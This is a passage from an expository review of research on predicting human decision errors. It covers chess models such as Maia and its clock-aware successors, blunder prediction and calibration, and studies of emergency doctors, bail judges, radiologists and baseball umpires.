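The tournament formats differed as well. The championships were single events of 15 rounds, and the online players met in short matches of four games. A player who is behind in a short match has to take risks in positions that would otherwise end in a draw, and an engine will mark some of those risks as errors. But undetected cheating cannot explain the result, because computer help would have made the online games look better.

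The published version of the study, from 2022, covers more online tournaments, from April to November 2020, and compares 20 players' online games with their own games at the 2018 and 2019 championships. It estimates a loss of 130 rating points online, with errors about 7.5% larger. The effect was strongest in the first two online tournaments and then declined.

*Online elite chess and cognitive performance during the pandemic* (2022), a commentary on the published version, argues that the data cannot separate the effect of online play from that of the pandemic. Anxious players might have done worse anywhere, and the effect could have declined because they got used to the pandemic rather than to the screen. When the researchers controlled for how strict the lockdown was in each player's country, the average effect of playing online was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.172). This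 is only weak evidence against an online effect, because lockdowns happened only during the online tournaments and the control therefore largely duplicates the variable for online play. But the commentary is right that the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A clean test would have needed some players to compete in person during the same months.

### Which conditions matter most

Three of these conditions have estimates in rating points:

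| Condition | Players | Equivalent loss in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar but inferior solution on the board | 70 experts | about 550–630 |
| Fine particles one standard deviation higher | 121 club players | about 220 |
| First online tournament instead of playing in person | 8 elite players | 219 |
| Online tournaments through November 2020 | 20 elite players | 130 |

The first row is probably in the right place, but the order below it is uncertain. Researchers chose the positions in the fixation experiments to produce the effect, so the results show how strong it can be, not how often it occurs in games. The air-quality figure would be considerably lower if the Bundesliga estimate is more accurate.

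These numbers look large partly because a player's rating has a modest effect on any single move. The amateur data from solved endings suggest that 600 rating points roughly halve the error rate, so anything that raises the error rate by a quarter has about the same effect as a rating 200 points lower. A difference of 0.2 in blunder potential changes the error rate more than 600 rating points do, so an ordinary difference between two positions matters more than air quality or the venue.

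The estimates in the 2020 paper on online play can be compared with each other because they come from a single model of the same moves. The table converts them to show how much larger the errors were, among moves worse than the engine's best.

| Change | Increase in the size of errors |
|---|---|
| Twice as many positions for the engine to examine | about 26% |
| Playing online | about 17% |
| Half as much time left on the clock | about 9% |
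| One more game already played that day | about 2%, not statistically significant |

The difficulty of the position again ranks first. However, only the online row comes from an accidental change in conditions. The clock and complexity figures have the usual weakness of game records.

The last row is a rough test of fatigue, and it shows little effect. The players had at most four earlier games on the same day, and they were professionals with a strong incentive to concentrate, so the result is weak evidence about a tenth hour of work. The effect of heat is harder still to put on the rating scale. The temperature in the German church hall varied between 22 and 29 degrees, but Künn and colleagues used it only as a control, and 21 evenings would be too few to measure its effect separately. Thinking time can't be put on the scale either. The Monaco games and Moxley's experiment both show that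 more of it helps, but the Monaco result is about blunders, while Moxley's is about the improvement from a first idea to a final choice.

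## Models trained to predict the next mistake

The difficulty of a position predicts errors better than air quality or venue does. In solved endings, the best measure of difficulty is the share of moves that lose, but most positions have not been solved. To predict errors without a solution, researchers use a strong engine to label millions of past moves as errors or sound moves, then train a neural network to distinguish positions where players erred from those where they didn't. The trained network can estimate the chance of an error from the board alone, without the engine.

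### Predicting the move a person will play

The leading models of human chess play grew out of DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program designed to win. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network gives every legal move a probability, and a search then explores the promising ones. The engine Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero. In 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced Maia, which uses the same kind of network. The main differences are that Maia learns from games between people on Lichess and does not search.

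For each training position, Maia assigns a probability to every move. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the move the person played. A *p* of 50% gives a penalty of 0.7, and a *p* of 5% gives 3.0. Training adjusts the network slightly to lower this penalty and repeats the process over hundreds of millions of positions. On average, the penalty is smallest when the probabilities match how often people play each move, including the bad ones. An engine's training instead rewards good moves, regardless of how often people play them.

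The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. At their best, the versions picked the human's move 51% to 53% of the time. Stockfish picked it 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela at most 46%. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Chess sites usually make an engine beatable by limiting how far it searches. The weakened engine makes about as many mistakes as a weaker person, but different ones. The researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish with different search limits, and all of them predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The strongest version was the best predictor even for fairly weak players. Each Maia model, by contrast, was most accurate for players rated close to those in its training data.

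An accuracy of 53% is better than it sounds, because a player does not always choose the same move in the same position.

### Predicting the error directly

In the same paper, the researchers trained separate networks to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, meaning one that lowers the player's winning chances by 10 percentage points or more. The labels came from the roughly 10% of Lichess games that have Stockfish evaluations, usually because a player asked for them. They left out the fastest games and all moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. The training set had 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and the test set had 9 million of each.

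The researchers compared a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; a fully connected network, which is a simple neural network; and a residual convolutional network, the type used in AlphaZero, which detects local patterns on the board.

| Method | Board only | Board plus ratings, clocks and engine score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
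| Residual convolutional network | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Part of the gain from top to bottom comes from more training data, because the random forests learned from only 3 million moves. The gain from left to right is also hard to attribute, because the extra information includes Stockfish's score for the position. The researchers count a move as a blunder if it loses 10 points of winning chances, and a player who is twelve pawns down has too little left for that to happen. The score helps the network identify many such positions but doesn't measure skill or time pressure. The 4 points in the last row are therefore an upper limit on what ratings and clocks add to that network.

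Anderson and colleagues reached 75% in solved endings with a few simple counts taken from a perfect solution. The network reached 67.7% on whole games without a solution, which is more impressive, although the two tests use different positions and definitions of error.

The researchers also predicted whether more than 10% of the players who faced a position had blundered, using only positions that had occurred more than ten times. Their best network was right 76.9% of the time from the board alone, on a test set again split evenly between the two outcomes. They suggest that this is easier than predicting one player's error because grouping decisions averages out some of the noise.

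The grouping is still noisy. For example, a position that came up 11 times goes in the error-prone group if it had two or more blunders. If its true error rate is 15%, it lands in the wrong group almost half the time, and if the true rate is 5%, it does so about one time in ten. A perfect predictor would therefore score well below 100% on such positions. The sample also contains almost no middlegames, because exact middlegame positions seldom recur.

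A model like Maia, which predicts human moves, could in principle predict errors too. The predicted chance of a blunder would be the sum of the probabilities the model gives to the legal moves that an engine marks as blunders. The researchers tried predicting errors with their move predictors and report, without figures, that the specialised networks did far better. Later models of human play are judged mainly on how accurately they predict moves, so it is unclear whether a specialised network would still be much better at predicting errors.

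Move accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model predicts mistakes, because it depends only on the model's first choice. If 40% of players find the one good move in a position and the other 60% are spread evenly over six blunders, an ideal model's first choice is the good move, even though the chance of a blunder is 60%. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly objects that move accuracy misses the natural variability of human decisions.

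This also qualifies the claim in *Otter* that its model, like all earlier models of human chess, underpredicts blunders. The claim is plainly true of the moves a model ranks first, but it need not be true of the probabilities the model assigns. The best test of those probabilities, described below, found a model whose blunder rate was almost exactly the human one.

### From Maia to Maia-3

The nine original Maia versions were trained separately, so their predictions for neighbouring ratings can contradict each other. For example, they may predict that a 1300 player will find the right move, a 1400 player will miss it and a 1500 player will find it. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It was trained on 169 million games and matched 53.25% of human moves, compared with 51.39% for the best original version.

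The new model also assigned higher probabilities to the moves people actually played, and the gain was larger for mistakes than for best moves. Perplexity, which summarizes these probabilities as roughly the number of equally likely moves the model is choosing between, fell from 4.67 to 4.07.

Tang and colleagues checked whether predictions were consistent across ratings by counting the positions in which the predicted probability of the correct move rises with every step up in rating. This held in about 1% of positions for the original Maia and 27% for Maia-2. The test is strict, since a single small dip is enough to fail a position. A good model should also fail in some positions, because Anderson and colleagues found endings where stronger players err more. Tang and colleagues say they deliberately built Maia-2 to encourage smooth predictions without enforcing them.

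*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which processes each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and also receives the previous seven positions. On about 884,000 positions from fast Lichess games, it matched 57.1% of the players' moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie, the previous record holder, and 52.0% for Maia-2. The comparison is a little unfair to Maia-2, which was trained on slower games and receives no earlier positions. Maia-3's advantage grows with the players' ratings.

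The official broadcast of the November 2026 world championship match between Gukesh and Sindarov used this technique to show each player's likely next move, with a percentage. According to The New Indian Express, the Indian grandmaster Vidit Gujrathi built the program, called Kibitz, because viewers are baffled when players ignore the engine's suggestions. Hindustan Times' *Why Vidit Gujrathi chose AI as his next move* reports that in July the program's first choice matched the player's move 56% of the time, and one of its first three choices did so 86% of the time, on what Gujrathi called a fairly small set of games.

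Always guessing Stockfish's best move might predict elite players' moves about as well as Kibitz, which gets 56% right. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter found that professionals play Stockfish's best move 56.5% of the time in classical games, though the samples differ. Kibitz's probabilities may still be much better than that guess. They would be useful for predicting errors in cases where Kibitz gives a high probability to a move the engine rejects.

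### Models of one player

Two players with the same rating make different mistakes. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang et al., 2022) fine-tuned Maia separately on the games of each of 400 Lichess players. The personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the closest ordinary Maia, but they needed many games per player. With 1,000 games, the personal model was less accurate than the ordinary one (49.7% against 52.7%). It was about 2 points more accurate with 5,000 games and about 5 points more accurate with 40,000.

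The personal models could also identify players. The researchers ran all 400 models on 100 games by an unknown player and picked the one that predicted the moves best. That model belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time. When they used only moves that lost more than 10 points of winning chances, the figure was 98.9%, so a player's mistakes are at least as distinctive as her moves overall.

Two details weaken this result a little. First, much of the success in identifying players comes from openings, which players repeat from game to game. Without the first 30 moves (15 by each side), the success rate on all moves fell to 55%, still far above the 0.25% expected from guessing. Second, the paper counts roughly 35% of all moves as blunders, several times the rate in other Lichess data, so its "blunders" may include many moves that most researchers would call inaccuracies.

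Few people have played 5,000 games online. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) cut the number needed to 20. They first trained Maia-2 further on a set of very active players of all strengths. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar people in that set, and the model starts from their settings and adjusts them to the 20 games. This raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2%. Training Maia-2 directly on the new player's games gained only about half a percentage point.

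When Anderson and colleagues compared players in exactly the same position in solved endings, ratings separated errors from sound moves only 62% of the time. The personal models' results help explain why, since some of what ratings miss is evidently stable personal habit. But those models' gains are in predicting moves, and the gain in predicting errors may not be as large.

### Adding the clock

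The Maia models learn nothing about time trouble because their training data exclude, as noisy, every move after a player's clock falls below 30 seconds. Errors are most frequent in that part of the game. *Otter*, which receives the time left as an input, gained 2.4 points of move accuracy from information about time, and the gain was similar at every rating.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, by Victor Dziwniel and Tianxiang Lu, is a more careful test. They trained two copies of a Maia-3-style network on 1.8 billion positions, including very fast games and time scrambles. One copy received the time format, both players' clocks and how long the last eight moves had taken. The other received zeros instead. They tested both on positions from games played in May 2026, after the training period.

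Overall, the model with clock information matched 56.2% of players' moves, compared with 55.5% for the model without it. The gap was 0.6 percentage points when players had more than half their time left and 2.5 points when they had less than 5%. Clock information improved predictions more for stronger players, perhaps because they manage their time more systematically.

The difference between the two models is clearer in the quality of their moves. Human players lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had ample time and 136 when they were down to the last 5% of it. The clock-aware model's average loss stayed within a few centipawns of theirs throughout. The clock-blind model, which had learned a single average of relaxed and hurried play, played worse than the humans when time was ample and better when it was short, by 15 centipawns per move in the last 5%.

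Dziwniel and Lu then took 183,426 positions that players had actually faced in time trouble and compared four sets of moves for the same positions. For the models, they sampled each move from the model's probabilities and graded it with Stockfish.

| Who chose the moves | Blunders |
|---|---|
| The people who played the games | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware model, true clock | 11.4% |
| Clock-blind model | 9.5% |
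| Clock-aware model, comfortable clock | 9.0% |

The model's error rate is nearly identical to the human rate when the model has the true clock, but without the clock it misses about a sixth of the blunders. The last row replaces both the time left and the recent thinking times with relaxed values, which lowers the blunder rate by 2.4 points. The board positions are the same, so the whole drop comes from the information about time.

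These rates are averages over many positions, and matching an average is easier than predicting which moves will be blunders. The results on move quality also come from only one training run per model. Three shorter pairs of runs reproduced the gain in move accuracy but did not cover blunders.

Dziwniel and Lu also compared a larger version with Maia-3. The larger version was 1.3 points more accurate across all the test positions, but only 0.4 points more accurate on the kind of position that Maia-3 was designed for. Its lead was 4.9 points when players had less than 5% of their time left, but 4.3 of those points disappeared when they gave it the clock readings of a random other position.

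### What a false clock shows about people

Changing the clock in the model's input shows how strongly the model's moves depend on the clock, but it does not prove that the people in those games would have blundered 2.4 points less often with more time.

The players the model learned from ran low on time for different reasons, some of which may also have made them play badly. A player having a bad day, for example, might think slowly and blunder, and extra time would not help. The model receives players' ratings but not their form that day, so it would learn to associate a low clock with blunders. Changing the clock input to a comfortable time would then lower the model's blunder rate even if time pressure did no harm. In effect, the model would predict the moves of people who usually have plenty of time, which may differ from what these players would have done with more time. Positions typical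 of a late scramble also rarely occur with a full clock, so the model has few examples to learn from.

Dziwniel and Lu write that their results describe "models fitted to that data rather than human behavior itself". Still, the test holds the positions fixed, and the experiments and tournament comparisons that vary thinking time also suggest that more time prevents errors. So a good part of the 2.4 points is probably a real effect of thinking time, but only a study that assigns time at random could measure how much.

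Similarly, when given a higher rating, Maia-2 predicts the likely move of a stronger player, which may not be the move the original player would choose after improving.

A model can also make the same mistake as a human for a different reason. *Playing Dumb* examined more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal state could identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Retraining only the network's final layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%.

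The network set to novice level still contains most of the information needed to play well. A real novice who makes the same move may have missed the threat completely, or may have seen it and reacted badly, and we can't tell which from the model. This is a serious objection to using the model to explain why novices err, though it can still be used to forecast when they will.

### How many warnings would be right

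Maia's error predictor is right 71.7% of the time on a test set in which half the moves are blunders. Errors are rare in real games, so most of its warnings there would be false. If 5% of moves are errors and the predictor is equally accurate on errors and sound moves, it would flag 36 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 moves but also 269 sound moves, so about 12% of its warnings would be right.

Odds show what would improve this. Before the warning, the odds of an error are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A warning multiplies them by the rate at which the predictor flags errors, divided by the rate at which it flags sound moves:

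odds after a warning = 1/19 × 0.717/0.283 = 0.133, which is a chance of 11.8%.

For half of the warnings to be right, the multiplier would have to be 19, which requires 95% accuracy on both blunders and other moves. No published model comes near that, and probably none can, because people in identical positions choose differently for reasons that aren't recorded. Warnings are more reliable where errors are more common. At the 11.6% blunder rate of the time-trouble positions, the same predictor's warnings would be right 25% of the time if it were as accurate there. This is only a guess, because the researchers excluded such moves.

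One can also ask the model for a probability in place of a yes or no. Such a predictor is calibrated if, among all the moves to which it gives a 20% chance of error, about 20% turn out to be errors. The raw output of Maia's error predictor cannot be calibrated for ordinary games, because half of its training batches contained only blunders. An output of 50% means that the position looks equally typical of errors and sound moves, and the chance of an error is then just the base rate. If the output is accurate for a half-and-half mixture, multiplying its odds by 1/19 corrects it:

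| Raw output | Chance of an error when 5% of moves are errors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people judging whether cells are blasts (immature blood cells), models the logarithm of the true odds as α times the logarithm of the stated odds, plus β. Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0. If α is below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme, while β measures a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Training on equal numbers of blunders and sound moves changes only β, which here is −ln 19, or about −2.9, because sound moves outnumber blunders 19 to 1.

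The study separates calibration from discrimination, which is how well the probabilities distinguish the two kinds of case. Correcting β changes every probability but not their order. A badly calibrated predictor can therefore still be good at ranking decisions by risk, which is enough for a coach or supervisor who can review only some of them.

How much it helps depends on how the predictor's scores for errors and sound moves overlap. The next table assumes that 5% of moves are errors and that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the predictor correctly classifies 71.7% of errors and 71.7% of sound moves.

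| Moves flagged, riskiest first | Errors caught | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the yes-or-no rule) | 72% | 12% |
| 10% | 41% | 20% |
| 5% | 27% | 27% |
| 1% | 9% | 43% |

Reviewing the riskiest 5% of moves would find more than five times as many errors as reviewing 5% at random, but would miss nearly three-quarters of all errors. The last row is the least certain, because it depends most on the shape assumed for the curves.

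A model may also rank decisions correctly for new people even when its probabilities are wrong for them. In the curves that Anderson and colleagues fitted to solved endings, an elite player's odds of erring are 15% of an amateur's at every level of blunder potential. A predictor calibrated on amateurs would therefore overstate elite players' odds nearly sevenfold but still rank the endings in the same order.

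## Doctors, judges and umpires

Researchers have to evaluate a doctor's decision to test a patient for a heart attack, or a judge's decision to release a defendant, using later outcomes and statistical forecasts of what was likely to happen, because no program can grade these decisions the way an engine grades chess moves.

Experts may also have private information, facts missing from the researcher's data, such as how ill a patient looked. And they may want something other than what the researcher measures. A judge who releases a 19-year-old with several missed court dates may have misjudged the risk, or judged it correctly and decided that jail would do a teenager more harm.

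### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge at a New York City bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on how likely the defendant is to miss a court date if released. Suppose two judges in the same courthouse each hear 1,000 defendants with similar ages, charges and records.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 |
| Released and missed court | 140 (20%) | 225 (25%) |
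| Jailed | 300 | 100 |
| Possible number of missed court dates if the judge had released everyone | 140 to 440 | 225 to 325 |

Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, which is known as the selective labels problem. The people the strict judge released missed court 20% of the time, so a program trained on her cases would forecast the same rate for the 300 she jailed. But she had seen the defendants in court and may have jailed exactly those who would have disappeared, and her records can't show whether she did.

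The lenient judge's records narrow the range. If the court assigns cases at random, the two groups of defendants differ only by chance, so between 225 and 325 of the strict judge's defendants would have missed court if she had released everyone. She released 140 of these, so the other 85 to 185 were among the 300 she jailed, a rate of 28% to 62%. She therefore had useful private information, and the forecast of 20% was too low for the people she jailed. Whether she was right to jail them still depends on how she weighs a needless detention against a missed court date.

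### Testing for heart attacks

Researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date, but they can observe what happens to a patient whom a doctor decides not to test, and an undetected heart attack often shows itself within weeks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used such later outcomes to study 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015 in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2022.

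The researchers define a heart attack as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is to pass an instrument into those arteries, which costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries a small risk of stroke and kidney failure. Some patients have a cheaper stress test first. If the doctors find a blockage, they usually open it with a metal tube called a stent. Only 2.9% of visits led to either test, and 14.6% of the tested patients received treatment, which the researchers count as a positive result.

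They trained a program to predict the chance of a positive result from 16,405 facts in the hospital's records when the patient arrived. They used the program only to sort new patients by risk, then looked at what had happened to those patients, rather than assuming the program was right when it disagreed with a doctor.

Among tested patients, the share with a positive result rose from 1% in the tenth with the lowest forecast risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, but the figure was about $1.35 million in the lowest-risk fifth of patients and $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. With a limit of $150,000 per year of life gained, testing looks like good value on average, but the hospital should have skipped 62% of its tests.

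Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted how many untested patients had a major cardiac event within 30 days, meaning a late diagnosis with heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. Under emergency medicine guidelines, doctors should consider a test when this risk is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% and 6.8% in the two highest bands of predicted risk. These bands held less than 1% of the untested patients and about 7% of the events. By the 2% standard, sending these patients home without a test was a mistake, but more than nine in ten of them had no event, so a reviewer who judged each decision by its outcome would have missed nearly all of the mistakes.

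A doctor whose hospital earns money from each test may test too many patients, but she would start with those at highest risk. If she tests patients with almost no risk and sends home others at high risk, she has ranked them wrongly, unless she had information that the program didn't have.

Doctors did know things that the program didn't. If the program's forecasts had been accurate, testing all the high-risk untested patients would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same group of visits. The researchers then gave a second program the patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors see but most research data lack. This lowered the forecast risk for all of the riskiest untested patients who had an ECG. Counting every disagreement with the program as a medical error would therefore have greatly overstated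 the number of errors. The count of later cardiac events avoids this problem because it doesn't use the forecast to fill in missing test results.

Doctors order an ECG for anyone they suspect of heart trouble, including people too frail for a stent, so a missing ECG suggests that they did not suspect a problem, not that they judged the patient too frail for treatment. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a cardiac event within 30 days. This is twice the threshold, but less than the 7.5% among all high-risk untested patients, so some of the doctors' decisions were well founded.

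The last check uses differences between shifts. The nurses who first assess patients influence what doctors do later, and some shifts send more patients for tests than others. A patient's shift depends on when she arrives, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who came at the same hour and on the same day of the week. On average, patients did no better on shifts that tested more. In the riskiest fifth, however, patients who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those on the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third.

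That effect seems too large to come from testing alone. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on the quarter of shifts with the most testing, and 5.8% on the quarter with the least. If 26 more patients in every hundred were tested and two or three fewer died, about one extra test in ten prevented a death within the year. Yet only about 8 in 100 of these patients would have died on a low-testing shift, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume that a stent reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or doctors on high-testing shifts may also be more careful in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that more careful doctors should also have helped low-risk patients, and they found no such benefit, though low-risk patients have less to gain from any kind of care. The result is good evidence that doctors test too few high-risk patients,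 but it doesn't reliably show how many lives more testing would save.

The number of patients the doctors should have tested but didn't is also uncertain, with estimates from 16% to 99.5% of the number they did test. The researchers again found both too much testing and too little in a national sample of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65. In that sample, 53% of tests were poor value, and the missed patients amounted to at least 18% of the number tested. These records contain no ECGs or laboratory results, so it is harder to rule out that the doctors acted on information the researchers didn't have.

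### What the doctors overlooked

Mullainathan and Obermeyer next asked how complicated the doctors' own judgment of risk was. They built statistical forecasts of risk that each used a limited number of variables, one forecast for each number up to 1,500. The forecast that best predicted the test results used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted whom the doctors chose to test used 49. The extra information in the larger forecast helped predict who had a blockage but was unrelated to the doctors' choices.

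The doctors seem to have paid attention to a few dozen good indicators and neglected many weak ones that add up, as we would expect from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. This finding covers only recorded variables, however, and a doctor who ignores old laboratory results may instead be using information that isn't in the record, such as the look on the patient's face.

Doctors gave most of the 49 variables roughly the right weight, but they gave too much to chest pain. Chest pain does make a blockage more likely, but patients who had it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same forecast risk. Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms in general, slightly too much to age and sex, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs.

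There is more than one possible reason for this. Chest pain is hard to ignore, and it is also the stereotypical symptom of a heart attack. To separate the two, the researchers measured how stereotypical each symptom is by dividing its frequency among patients with a blockage by its frequency among patients without one:

P(symptom | blockage) / P(symptom | no blockage).

People can easily mistake a high likelihood ratio for a high risk. Suppose that 1% of patients have a blockage, and that chest pain occurs in half of those patients and in 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 10, but only about 9% of patients with chest pain have a blockage, and half of the blockages occur in patients without chest pain.

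Nine of the 16 symptoms studied had a ratio above 1. Once the researchers accounted for these nine, other symptoms hardly affected the decision to test. The 7% of patients with the most stereotypical symptoms were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than their forecast risk could explain, an increase equivalent to moving from the middle of the risk ranking to the top 2%. Of the high-risk patients whom doctors failed to test, 99.4% were in the fifth of patients whose symptoms most understated their risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of the work exploratory, and the measure rests on only nine yes-or-no variables. Doctors may also have learned something from patients with chest pain that is missing from the records. But among tested patients, symptoms did not predict a positive result beyond what the full forecast captured.

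### Testing more and seeing better

How often a doctor tests patients is a weak signal of her errors. On low-testing shifts, doctors in the hospital tested 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients and 82% fewer of the highest-risk ones than on high-testing shifts, so they cut useful tests as well as wasteful ones.

Radiologists provide a clearer example. Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses* reports that, across 4.67 million chest X-rays from the emergency rooms of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often also missed the most cases. If radiologists differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed it most often would miss the fewest. Pneumonia suits this kind of research because patients with missed cases eventually develop clear symptoms, which reveal the error.

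*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) shows how to separate differences in skill from differences in preferences when hospitals assign cases more or less at random. A less skilled radiologist can miss fewer cases of pneumonia by diagnosing it more often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A skilled radiologist might diagnose 60 patients and miss four cases, while a less skilled one diagnoses 120 and misses ten. Pressing the second radiologist to diagnose fewer patients would reduce false alarms but cause more missed cases.

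Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, review the wider research on doctors and report that beliefs, colleagues, financial incentives and time constraints also influence their decisions. They judge that the use of this research in improving health care is still limited.

### Bail decisions

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked with Anderson on chess endings, also led a study of bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that the judges had at the hearing. When the program made the decisions in a simulation, crime by released defendants fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Violent crime and racial disparities also fell,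 so the judges had not accepted more crime overall in order to reduce either one. The researchers partly addressed the selective labels problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

These gains do not show that any particular judge predicted badly. Suppose two judges both estimate risk perfectly, but one jails everyone above 30% and the other jails everyone above 50%. The first will jail some defendants at 35% and the second will release some at 45%. A program that swapped those defendants would reduce crime without jailing more people, even though neither judge had misjudged anyone's risk.

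In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) derives the conditions under which a researcher can conclude that a judge made prediction mistakes. Some recorded facts about defendants must affect only the judge's forecast, not her preferences. Otherwise any pattern of decisions could be deliberate, because she might apply a different standard to each type of defendant. The researcher also needs some limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court if released. Without one, it is possible that the judge had perfect private information and that everyone she jailed would have missed court.

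With both conditions in place, the test compares groups of defendants. Suppose that a judge may treat young defendants more leniently than older ones but uses the rest of the file only to predict. Among the young, she releases everyone whose chance of missing court, given all she knows, is below some threshold *t*, and jails everyone above it. Now sort the young defendants into groups by recorded risk. In every group, the people she released miss court at a rate of at most *t*, and the people she jailed would have done so at a rate of at least *t*. Therefore

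highest rate among the released, in any group ≤ lowest rate among the jailed, in any group.

A judge's private information cannot explain a violation, because she has already used it in deciding who is above *t*. Nobody knows the right-hand side, so the researcher replaces it with the highest value that the records of more lenient judges allow, which was 62% in the example of the two judges. A judge can therefore make many mistakes and still pass the test. The strict judge would fail only if she had also released another group of the same age that missed court more than 62% of the time.

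Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, a total of 243,118 cases. About half failed at the 5% significance level. After a correction for testing 25 judges at once, 20% to 32% still failed, depending on whether the researchers allowed judges to care directly about race, age or the seriousness of the charge. The well-known estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes therefore comes from five of these 25 judges. The share that failed was at least 64% when a new arrest also counted as a bad outcome.

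The judges who failed the test reacted too little to risk, treating defendants with very low and very high risks of missing court more alike than they should have. The main weakness of the result is the assumption about preferences. For instance, a judge may be lenient towards defendants with families, and the data do not record family circumstances. If those defendants are also more likely to miss court, she would fail the test without having misjudged anyone's risk. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform.

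Rambachan estimates that, for judges who failed the test, letting a program decide only the cases at the extremes of risk would do at least as well as the judges did. Replacing these judges entirely could make things better or worse, depending on how one weighs a missed court date against a needless detention. So their private information and discretion were probably useful in ordinary cases. However, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

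### Umpires and the edge of the strike zone

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate must immediately call it a strike if it passed through the strike zone or a ball if it missed. The umpire's job is simply to be accurate, and cameras record where the ball went, so selective labels are not a problem.

The difficulty of a call depends largely on how close the pitch was to the edge of the zone. In a simple model, the umpire sees the ball's position with a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a pitch at distance *d* from the edge, the chance of a wrong call is

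Φ(−*d*/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The middle column of the table uses σ = 1.5 inches, chosen only for illustration. In the last column, the umpire also acts as if the edge were 0.2 inches further in.

| Distance inside the zone | Wrong calls | Wrong calls if the umpire shrinks the zone slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 inches | 50% | 55% |
| 1 inch | 25% | 30% |
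| 3 inches | 2% | 3% |
| 6 inches | almost none | almost none |

The game situation also affects umpires' accuracy. Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*, studied about 3.2 million calls in Major League Baseball. Umpires were more accurate when a call was more likely to affect the result of the game, and less accurate after a run of important calls. According to the Hechinger Report, the average umpire's accuracy rose from the 50th percentile to the 73rd at a pivotal moment and fell to the 45th just afterwards. Errors did not increase after the two-minute break between half-innings, so even a short rest seems to restore attention. Umpires were also less attentive when they could expect more important calls later in the game, as if they were saving effort.

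Umpires' accuracy improves much more during a pivotal moment than it falls afterward. An observer looking for likely errors would therefore do better to look at unimportant calls than at tired umpires, although errors on unimportant calls do the least harm.

### The previous decision

Errors can also depend on the previous decision. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that umpires, asylum judges and loan officers all tended to make the opposite decision from their last one, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. An umpire who has just called a strike is a little less likely to call the next pitch a strike.

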